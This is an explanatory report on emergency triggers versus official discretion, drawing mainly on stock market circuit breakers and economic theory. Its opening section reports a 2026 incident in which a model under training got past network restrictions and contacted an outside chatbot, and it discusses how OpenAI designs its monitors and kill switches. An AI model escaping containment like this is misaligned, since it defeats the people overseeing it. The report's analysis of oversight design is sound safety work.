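# Automatic Triggers and Official Judgment in Declaring Technology Emergencies

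## Rules, judgment and the cost of being wrong

An emergency response can start by rule, when a measured quantity crosses a threshold set in advance, or by judgment, when an official decides that the situation is an emergency and orders the response. Stock exchanges, nuclear plants, health agencies and bank supervisors have used one or the other, and often both, for decades. AI companies and legislators now face the same choice. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run by hand.

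### Detecting, declaring and responding

An emergency stop depends on three steps that people often treat as one. Detecting means noticing that something has changed. Declaring means deciding that the change counts as an emergency, so that emergency measures may begin. A person can make that decision, or a rule written earlier can determine it. Responding means carrying out the measures. In the September incident, the response failed even though detection worked. The acknowledgement falls somewhere between those two steps, since a person who acknowledges an alert has seen it but hasn't necessarily decided anything.

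OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its documentation for outside developers, describes a monitor that checks whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) is following its user's instructions. It treats flagging, blocking and stopping an agent as separate steps. A flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and it doesn't establish that anyone broke a policy. When the monitor registers a block, the developer still has to check that the agent stopped. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it did earlier.

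Response times are easy to misread for the same reason. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the company's central system for stopping models in its research clusters, gives 35 seconds as the time from the decision to intervene until the model's output halts. That figure excludes the other two steps, whose times appear in an earlier document, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying, and it gave staff another 30 minutes to work out whether the most serious alerts were false. If those targets still applied when the 35-second system came in, an hour could pass before the decision to intervene.

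A kill switch, meaning any technical means of quickly stopping or restricting an AI system, belongs to the responding step, whoever orders its use. Having one does not settle who may use it or on what evidence. The switch may also no longer work after a loss of control, which usually means that an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and that control is very hard or impossible to regain.

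### Four designs

Most arrangements for starting an emergency response come close to one of these:

- An automatic trigger starts the response when a measured condition holds, with no further decision by a person. Under the safeguards that OpenAI set out in November 2026, training work stops by itself if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as a Japanese news site reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
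- Automatic with override means that the response starts by rule and a named person may stop or reverse it. OpenAI has a monitor of this sort for models that work on long tasks: it can pause the session, and the user may let the model carry on if the alarm turns out to be false.
- A conditional power lets an official act, but only after a condition defined in advance has come about. A harbour master who may close the port once the wind passes a set speed, and who may also leave it open, has a conditional power.
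- Full discretion leaves the whole matter to an official, who makes a discretionary declaration: a decision, on judgment, that an emergency exists and that emergency measures may begin. A US president can declare a national emergency under a 1976 act that does not define the term.

Automatic triggers include circuit breakers and parametric triggers. A circuit breaker is an automatic, temporary halt, named after the electrical switch and used in markets before anyone proposed it for AI. A parametric trigger is a contract term that releases money when published figures, such as a death count, reach set values.

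Real arrangements don't always fit the list. Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger is not automatic, because people stop the activity, but they have much less freedom than the harbour master because they have to stop it if they are still in doubt. Rules of this kind put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and that can matter more than whether a person or a machine takes the final step.

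### When to pay for the decision

Lawyers have long had a version of this argument, about whether to use rules or standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anybody acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, in a particular case.

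Either way somebody has to do the work of deciding, and the economic question is when it costs less. Writing a good rule is expensive, but the expense comes once. Applying a standard is expensive every time. Say that a rule costs R to write and r to apply on each occasion, while judging a case under a standard costs j. Over n occasions the rule is cheaper when R + nr is less than nj, or

n > R / (j − r).

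If the rule costs 100 to write and 2 to apply, and each judgment costs 12, the rule is cheaper overall after ten cases. Rules therefore suit situations that recur in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied ones. Kaplow adds that rules have a benefit not counted in these figures, because people can adjust their behaviour more easily to a rule they can read in advance than to a standard whose content is decided after they have acted.

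A rule for emergencies can be worth writing even if it is used only once. Emergencies are rare and seldom alike, which seems to favour standards, but the cost of judgment, j, is highest during an emergency because it then includes the harm that builds up while officials gather facts and consult lawyers.

The usual complaint about rules is that they catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate choices, so a rule written in advance can in principle have as many exceptions as a careful judge would allow. This answers the complaint when drafters know what kinds of cases to expect. It helps less with a new technology, because nobody has seen enough cases to list the exceptions, and a detailed rule may just be wrong in more places.

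### Why an official may not keep a promise

Kaplow's argument depends on costs. Economists have another argument for rules that would hold even if judgment cost nothing and were always correct. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined officials who want what is best for society, know how the economy works and choose the best available action each time. Those officials can still do worse than officials bound by rules, because other people anticipate what they will do.

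Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses are up, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build any, but prospective owners can see that it will want to once the houses are there. So they build their houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

In an invented example, a group of owners gains 4 from living by the river instead of inland. Dams would cost the public 10, and floods without dams would cost the owners 30. If the owners believed the government would not build dams, they would stay inland and nobody would lose anything. Once they have built by the river, the government spends 10 on dams to prevent a loss of 30. The owners gain 4 and the public loses 10, so society as a whole loses 6, even though each decision was sensible.

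In the paper's notation there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, so x₁ is a function X₁(π₁, π₂); likewise x₂ is a function X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). An official who waits until period two takes x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

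(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone who could choose the whole plan at the start, and bind everyone to it, would add a term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This is the effect of expected period-two policy on what people do in period one. For the flood plain, it is the effect of expected dams on the decision to build there. The official in period two reasonably leaves it out, because people have already acted by then. The two plans agree only if expectations of π₂ don't affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect S.

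The Nobel committee (2004) put this problem of time consistency at the centre of Kydland and Prescott's contribution. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, a look back at their paper, Stokey (2003) stressed that the problem arises without a greedy despot, even when households have identical tastes. Kydland and Prescott themselves wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is not that they are "stupid or evil".

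Kydland and Prescott also contrast their argument with an older one by Milton Friedman, who favoured rules because officials know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. For emergency triggers, better monitoring weakens Friedman's argument for rules, because a well-informed official needs less protection from error, but it does not weaken Kydland and Prescott's.

The same problem could arise with AI if a regulator announces that it will shut down any developer whose models cross a stated line. If developers believe the announcement, they stay well clear of the line and the regulator never has to shut anyone down. But suppose one developer crosses it after hospitals and banks have come to depend on its models. A shutdown would certainly cause a large disruption, while the harm it is meant to prevent may not come, so the regulator might let the developer carry on under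 conditions. A developer that can foresee this has less reason to stay clear of the line, and some reason to get hospitals and banks to depend on it.

An automatic trigger can make the threat believable if nobody can easily turn it off. An override weakens the threat, because whoever holds it must make the same comparison as the regulator on the day. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and they suggested making the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is minor for an ordinary tax rule, but it could cover every occasion on which a rule about emergencies matters, and it leaves open who decides that the exception applies.

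### Four ways to go wrong

A false activation is a response set off when there was no real emergency. A missed activation is a real emergency in which the trigger did not fire or no official made a declaration. Both can happen under any of the designs, and for a given quality of evidence, reducing one increases the other. Lowering the threshold, or appointing an official who is quicker to declare an emergency, reduces missed activations but adds false ones.

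Gaming means changing behaviour or reported numbers so that a trigger fires, or does not fire, to someone's advantage. A company that must report any outage longer than an hour has a reason to restart its systems after 59 minutes and let them fail again. A published threshold can also change behaviour when no one is trying to game it. If traders know the price at which trading will halt, they tend to hurry to act before the halt, which moves prices towards that threshold. This is called the magnet effect. Official discretion is harder to game, though people can still withhold information from an official, flood the official with it or lobby.

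Paralysis is delay or inaction by officials who have the power and enough evidence to act. An official who lacks legal authority or hasn't seen the data is not paralysed. This distinction is hard to apply in hindsight, when the signals that turned out to matter stand out from the hundreds that didn't. An automatic trigger can't be paralysed in this sense, but it can malfunction, and the people standing by may lose time because they assume it worked.

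### Why most alarms can be false

How far to trust an alarm depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. Take a monitor that checks 10,000 periods a year, or roughly one every 53 minutes. Five of the periods contain a real emergency. The monitor catches 99% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, which sounds like an excellent instrument. In an average year it produces these counts:

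| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| No emergency | 49.98 | 9,945.02 | 9,995 |
| Total | 54.93 | 9,945.07 | 10,000 |

There are about 50 false alarms to 5 true ones, so an alarm is right about 9% of the time. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of periods with a real emergency, h the share of emergencies that the monitor catches and f the share of quiet periods that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

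p = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Improving h hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every emergency would be right only about 9% of the time when it rang. Cutting f helps much more. If f fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, about half the alarms would be real. The same would be true if the monitor stayed as it is and emergencies became ten times as common. A monitor's error rates alone are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its alarms. Judging that also requires an estimate of how often emergencies happen, which is the number people know least about when the kind of emergency is new.

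The more often a system checks for trouble, the lower its false-alarm rate, f, must be. OpenAI's August document describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. Even a tiny rate of false flags would then overwhelm the staff, so the flags pass through a series of slower automated investigators, which use more computing power, before anyone is paged. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

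Stacking monitors in this way can work very well in theory. Suppose two monitors, each with the error rates above, must agree before an alarm sounds. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from about 50 a year to one every four years, and an alarm is right about 95% of the time. However, misses double from one in twenty years to one in ten. Independence is also hard to achieve. Two monitors that use the same logs, or were trained on the same past incidents, will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second then adds much less than this calculation implies.

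### When an automatic stop beats waiting

An alarm that is wrong 91% of the time can still justify a stop, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, F the harm done by a needless stop, D the harm that a prompt stop averts, and s the share of D that can no longer be averted if a person checks first.

Suppose first that everything stops as soon as the alarm sounds. If the alarm is real, the stop averts all of D. If it is false, the stop wastes F. The expected loss is (1 − p)F. Now suppose instead that a person checks before anything stops, and that the check is always right. A false alarm then costs nothing beyond the person's time, which is small enough to ignore. A real one costs sD, the harm done during the check, so the expected loss is psD. The automatic stop is cheaper when psD is greater than (1 − p)F, which is to say when

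s > (1 − p)F / (pD).

If p = 0.09, F = 1 and D = 20, the averted harm is twenty times the harm from a needless stop, and the right-hand side is 0.91 / 1.8, or about 0.51. If checking loses more than about half the benefit of acting, it is better to stop at once, even though ten alarms in eleven are false. If F rises to 50 while p and D stay the same, the right-hand side is about 25. Since s cannot exceed 1, waiting is then always better, however slow the person is. At this value of p, once F exceeds about a tenth of D, no amount of delay justifies an automatic stop unless the alarm is made more reliable.

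The share s is easier to think about as time. If a check takes 30 minutes, as in OpenAI's August rule, and harm builds up at a steady rate, then with F = 1 the automatic stop is better when all the harm would be done within about an hour. If the harm would take a day, only 2% of it would occur during the check, so waiting is better. Harm that is complete before the alarm sounds, such as a password already published, doesn't count toward D, because no stop can avert it. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be finished before the monitor identifies a concern.

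An override reduces the harm from false activations. If a person can reverse a needless stop after a tenth of its harm has built up, F falls from 1 to 0.1 and the line falls from 0.51 to about 0.05. Acting first and checking afterwards is then the better policy for nearly any emergency that worsens with delay. An override helps more when the system can restart cleanly. With the session monitor that OpenAI describes, the user can let the work continue. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so for them much more of the harm occurs as soon as the stop happens.

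The formula rests on three assumptions that can each fail. One is that the review is perfect. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share m of real alarms, the loss from waiting rises to pD(s + m(1 − s)). With F = 1 and m = 0.2, the automatic stop is better once s passes 0.38 instead of 0.51. With m = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.01. A low p is a reason to have a person check alarms, but it also makes the checks worse over time. After a year in which ten of every eleven alarms were false, a reviewer could plausibly dismiss half of the real ones.

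The formula also assumes that F and D are known, and that whoever sets the trigger cares about both. In practice F is usually easier to estimate, because a stopped exchange or training run has an hourly cost that someone can look up, while D is a guess about something that did not happen. The two costs may fall on different people. A company that bears all of F but expects to bear only a tenth of D will put D at 2 where society would put it at 20. Its line is then about 5 instead of 0.51, so it will never choose an automatic stop for itself, even though its arithmetic is correct.

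The remaining assumption, an honest signal, requires p to stay the same after people learn that the trigger exists. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies here too, because a threshold fitted to past data may change the behaviour that produced the data. In their simulations of an investment tax credit, policymakers repeatedly estimated how firms behaved, chose the best policy for that behaviour, and found that the behaviour had changed in response. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, then got worse, and settled in a state clearly inferior to leaving the credit alone. In another, the adjustments swung more widely with every round. The firms were only planning ahead, not cheating. Someone who resets a trigger each time people adapt could end up in the same position, with each new value of p out of date by the next alarm.

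## Stock market circuit breakers in the United States

A shared trigger automatically pauses trading on every US stock exchange when overall share prices fall far enough in one day.

### How a market-wide halt works

Circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls 7% (Level 1), 13% (Level 2) or 20% (Level 3) below its previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's thresholds would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Level 1 and Level 2 halts last 15 minutes, and each can happen only once a day. A Level 3 halt closes the market for the rest of the day.

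From 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% or 13% no longer stops trading, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. A 20% fall stops trading at any time of day.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes the sequence. At 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., a shared data processor calculates the three thresholds and sends them out. From 9:30, when regular trading starts, it receives a new value of the index every second. Once the index is down 7%, the processor sends a breach message to the exchanges. The exchange that lists each stock then sends a halt message for that stock, and the other exchanges stop trading it. Traders can still enter and cancel orders on most exchanges during the halt. After 15 minutes, each listing exchange holds an auction to find a single price for the waiting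 orders, and trading resumes.

This chain relied on staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the market in S&P 500 futures. These contracts let traders bet on the index or protect themselves against a fall in it. CME didn't subscribe to the processor's messages, so its staff learned of each halt in March 2020 on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

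### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, traced much of the selling to a few institutions. Several of them used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fall. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The next day some clearing houses, which collect money from the losing side of trades and pay the winners, paid late. Rumours that they might fail made banks less willing to lend, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene.

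The Task Force recommended circuit breakers for three reasons. A pause gives firms time to settle what they owe and check that everyone is solvent. It also gives exchanges time to publicise the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which may attract buyers. Finally, knowing about halts in advance makes large investors less likely to believe they can always sell huge amounts quickly.

The Task Force acknowledged that halts can trap investors and interfere with hedging. It replied that trading had stopped in many places in October 1987 anyway, because order systems clogged and exchanges suspended individual stocks. It thought planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This is a good argument for halting a market that is about to break down, but a much weaker one for halting a market that is falling and still working, which was the situation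 at the first real halt.

### The halts of 27 October 1997

Under the 1988 rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Those thresholds equaled falls of 12% and 19% at the time. They stayed the same while share prices rose, so by July 1996 they equaled only 4.5% and 7%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 4.1% would soon have been enough to trigger the first halt.

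The officials who proposed the original thresholds expected to review them every quarter. The exchanges took more than eight years to raise them, even though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had been urging an increase. In early 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, which was still far too low. By that October, a 12% fall would have been about 926 points.

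The circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997, as turmoil in Asian markets led investors to sell US shares. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped until 3:06. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the day's loss had reached the 550-point threshold, which closed the market half an hour early. The Dow rose 4.71% the next day.

By this report's definition, both halts were false activations. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) noted that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. SEC staff interviewed the most active firms, all of which thought the threshold was too low. Most had simply waited out the first halt. The SEC testified in January 1998 that markets had been working efficiently when the breakers were triggered, with no sign of an approaching breakdown.

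The staff also looked for a magnet effect. Evidence on the first halt was mixed. The Dow had come within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge before the halt. The second halt showed more signs of one. Stocks in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the two halts. The average cost of trading one of these stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, measured by the effective spread, rose from 12.9 to 18.1 cents a share.

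Nearly all the firms told the SEC staff that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. They couldn't tell how much came from the threshold itself and how much from the prospect of an early close, which would leave traders holding their positions overnight. The staff concluded only that there may have been an effect, because the fall did not speed up steadily as the threshold approached and there were other reasons to sell.

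In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. They recalculated the equivalent number of points every quarter. To avoid another unnecessary early close, they ruled that a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not stop trading.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By about 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010 the Dow was down roughly 9%. Most of that loss came within minutes, and the index recovered almost as quickly. The market-wide breaker didn't trigger because the fall never reached 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have triggered it. Exchanges had changed the rules to prevent one kind of mistake, which left the market with no protection from a crash late in the day unless prices fell 20%.

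A much smaller breaker did fire. CME automatically paused a futures contract if its price was moving too fast, and at 2:45:28 it stopped S&P 500 futures for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reports that before the pause one seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and waiting orders to buy the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. It reports that after the pause selling pressure eased, buying interest grew, and the futures began to recover.

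Five seconds is too short for a person to rethink an investment, so if the pause helped, it was probably by giving trading programs time to place new orders. The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on that program stopping. But this was only one event, and prices might have started to recover at that moment without a pause.

Many individual stocks fell much further than the index. About 14% of securities fell by more than 10% from their 2:40 prices, and some traded for a cent. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (Connault, 2020), an article for the stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a market-wide halt would have been better that day. In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. The exchanges also switched from the Dow to the broader S&P 500, began to reset the thresholds daily, shortened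 the halts and moved the afternoon cut-off to 3:25.

Kaplow's account of rules treats writing a rule as work that lawmakers do once, but the exchanges and the SEC changed the circuit breaker rule in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2012, each time after the market had outgrown the previous version or exposed a fault in it.

### Price bands for single stocks

A crash in one stock may barely move the S&P 500, so individual stocks need their own limits. The SEC's first such limit was a five-minute halt in any covered stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule's weakness was that a mistaken trade could set off the halt.

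In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent price. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains the mechanism to the public. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% either side for the larger stocks and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for the rest. Both widths doubled around the opening and the close, but the exchanges removed some of that doubling in February 2020.

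The band moves with the average price over the previous five minutes. If a large stock has averaged $100, it can trade between $95 and $105, so a mistaken order to sell at $60 can't go through at that price. Trading continues as long as buyers and sellers can agree on a price inside the band. If the stock is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band can therefore stop a bad trade without halting trading in the stock, which the halts of 2010 could not do.

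Even so, the bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews's *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* estimates that exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a stock, accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. Nearly half of the shares that these funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening, because of other safeguards against a sell-off. Traders therefore had trouble working out what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell until they hit their bands. Although each safeguard was reasonable by itself, the delayed openings helped to trigger hundreds of halts. Halting a fund also kept out people who wanted to buy it cheaply, which would have pushed its price back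 up.

A trigger that takes its threshold from a data feed can both halt trading needlessly and let bad trades through if the feed is wrong. This happened on 3 June 2024, when the processor that publishes prices for stocks listed in New York sent out wrong price bands. Exchanges halted dozens of stocks whose prices had not really moved. The same fault let bad trades through, including some in Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway. The shares had closed above $600,000 and appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value before the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

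### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide thresholds set in 2012 were not triggered for almost eight years. Then, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days within two weeks. The times and prices below come from the MWCB Working Group, and falls are measured from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
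| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The circuit breaker worked mechanically. Trading halted promptly in all 9,000-plus stocks and funds, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts began.

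The index lagged the market, though. Until a stock has traded that day, the S&P 500 includes it at its price from the day before. If a third of the index has not yet opened and the rest is down 9%, the published index is down only 6%. Connault found that this happened on 9 March. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down 7% at about 9:10, before regular trading began. The index started the day at −3.6%, because many New York stocks had not opened, and took four minutes and 13 seconds to reach the threshold. An index calculated from current prices would have triggered the halt one second after the opening.

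### Did the halts calm the market?

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, studied intraday trades and quotes from the four days. According to Investment Executive, the federation found that after trading resumed, share prices stabilised on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

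*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reached a less comfortable result with a method called difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group that an event affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. If A is the affected group and B the comparison, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

By this measure, the halts made share prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the quoted spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept. But they increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that halts help to stabilise markets even though conditions are worse at first.

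In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a note for MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy, Kodres reports that prices fell steeply and seemed to accelerate as they neared the threshold, which Kodres took as a sign of a magnet effect. The note also cites the New York Stock Exchange, which observed that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day.

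Some of this disagreement is about timing. Spreads can be wide in the first minutes after an auction, and conditions can still improve over the following hours. The World Federation of Exchanges study, like the other statistical study, found wider spreads after the halts.

The dispute over the magnet effect is harder to settle, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, regular trading lasted one second before the halt. On 9 March, much of the index's fall towards −7% came from old prices dropping out of the calculation as stocks opened. A chart of the index would show this as a rush towards the threshold even if no trader was hurrying. Only the 18 March halt followed a long approach, a gradual fall over about two hours.

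The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect on different grounds. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt instead of settling at 7% or 13%, and that it fell 6.07% on 11 March without triggering a halt. This is decent evidence that the threshold did not cause the declines. It does little to show whether traders sold faster as the index approached the threshold, since selling can speed up near a threshold and the index can still fall past it.

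No study has a good estimate of what would have happened without the halts. A market-wide halt stops every US stock at once, so researchers can't compare halted stocks with US stocks that kept trading. They have to use other days, other markets or other kinds of halt, and days on which the index falls 7% are unlike other days. Even the choice between absolute and percentage changes can reverse the result. Suppose that volatility falls from 50 to 30 after a halt, and from 20 to 10 over the same hours on a day without one. The drop is 10 points larger on the day of the halt, which suggests that the halt lowered volatility. But the percentage drop is smaller, at 40% compared with 50%, which suggests that the halt slowed the decline in volatility.

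When the SEC decided whether to make the rules permanent, it declined to accept the exchanges' conclusion that the halts had calmed the market (*Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval*, 2022). Volatility is usually highest just after the opening and then declines, so a decline after a morning halt is weak evidence that the halt caused it. Some stocks had also become more volatile. The SEC approved the rules anyway because trading had stopped and restarted as intended, with no visible harm. This is a lower standard than showing a benefit, but four halts cannot support much more. The exchanges must now report on every halt within six months and review any day on which the market falls by more than 5%.

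### Closing a market by decision

After share prices in Hong Kong fell heavily on Monday 19 October 1987, the stock exchange's leaders used their own judgment to close it for the other four days of that week. Investors had no rule for how large a fall would lead to a closure or when trading would resume. When the exchange reopened on 26 October, share prices fell by about a third in a day.

Much of this loss would probably have happened anyway, because prices were falling around the world that month. But the closure itself also did harm. Investors who needed cash, including people who owed money on futures contracts, could not sell their shares for a week. The government and several banks had to arrange a rescue for the company that guaranteed those contracts.

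Discretion explains only part of what happened in Hong Kong. The closure there was ordered by officials rather than triggered by a rule, but it was also far longer than an American halt, and an official could order a 15-minute pause just as a rule could close a market for a week. Discretion did leave the length of the closure open. Once an exchange has closed because prices are falling, its leaders can find a reason to stay closed for as long as prices elsewhere keep falling. The American rule sets the reopening time before a panic begins.

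US officials also have discretionary powers, which Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) describes alongside the automatic rules. The SEC can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects. Discretion is useful in emergencies that don't begin with a fall in prices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US stock exchanges stayed closed for four trading days. A price threshold could not have triggered the closure, because the attacks came before the market opened. The Dow fell by about 7% when trading resumed.

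### Why a rule suits this market

Stock exchanges can measure the emergency they are worried about with a single public number, the fall in the S&P 500, because a collapse in prices is the emergency, or at least its main symptom. The index is also hard to manipulate. The MWCB Working Group considered using a futures contract or a fund as the reference but preferred an index, because one very large order can briefly distort the price of a single product. To trigger a halt through the index, someone would have to move the combined price of hundreds of large companies by 7%. The main weakness is that one company calculates the index. It did so in three separate data centres, but the SEC noted in 2022 that there was no fully independent backup.

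A new value of the S&P 500 arrives every second, so once stocks have opened, trading halts almost immediately after a large enough fall. Few other emergencies have comparable records, which go back decades and let the people who set the thresholds see how often a given rule would have halted trading. The index fell by 7% during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, including the four days in March 2020.

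The halt also lasts only 15 minutes, about 4% of a trading day, and ends without anyone having to decide that the danger is over. Kodres doubts that halts stop prices from overshooting but would keep them, partly because they give clearing houses time to check their members and collect money. Because a needless short halt does little harm, the trigger can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having. The 30-minute halt on 27 October 1997 was unnecessary, but most firms thought it was harmless. The second halt that day, also unnecessary, stopped trading until the next morning, and one firm that couldn't close out an options position lost more than $1 million.

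## Market halts that failed: China in 2016 and London nickel in 2022

A short halt does little harm if traders expect to be able to sell again in 15 minutes. They could not count on that under the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, and the regulator withdrew it after four trading days. The London Metal Exchange (LME) failed differently in March 2022, when its own staff switched off the automatic limits on nickel prices overnight while the managers who could stop trading were asleep.

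### Four days in January 2016

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, traces the Chinese rule to a crash in 2015. Between June and August that year, the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell by 45%. The China Securities Regulatory Commission consulted the public on a circuit breaker in September and announced the final version in December. If the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading would end for the day.

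On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which triggered a 15-minute halt. By 1:33 it was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January trading halted at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed at 9:58, after only about 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

The thresholds were tight for such a volatile market. The index had fallen by more than 5% on both 19 and 26 June 2015, and the regulator had those figures when it drafted the rule. The thresholds were also close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who still held shares had good reason to sell them at once. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second leads only to another 15-minute pause.

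### Why traders hurry towards a halt

Subrahmanyam (1994) built an early model of this magnet effect. Its traders have no inside knowledge of what shares are worth and need to trade for other reasons, perhaps to raise cash. Selling everything at once pushes the price down, so they normally spread their sales over two periods. When the price is near a halt threshold, waiting becomes risky, so they sell sooner. Their selling moves the price closer to the threshold, which makes waiting riskier for everyone else. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, point out that having a circuit breaker can therefore help to trigger a halt.

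A simplified example shows how strong the incentive can be. A trader has to sell N = 1,000 shares today, in up to two batches. Selling q shares at once costs kq² in lower prices. If k is $0.001, one batch of 1,000 costs $1,000, while two batches of 500 cost $500 in total. Let u be the chance that a halt prevents the second sale, and L = $4 the loss on each share left unsold. A trader who sells x shares now expects to lose

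kx² + (1 − u)k(N − x)² + uL(N − x),

which is smallest when

x = [2k(1 − u)N + uL] / [2k(2 − u)].

With no risk of a halt, the trader sells 500 of the 1,000 shares now. The trader sells 667 if the risk is 20% and all 1,000 if it is 50%, even though the trader's opinion of the shares is the same in each case.

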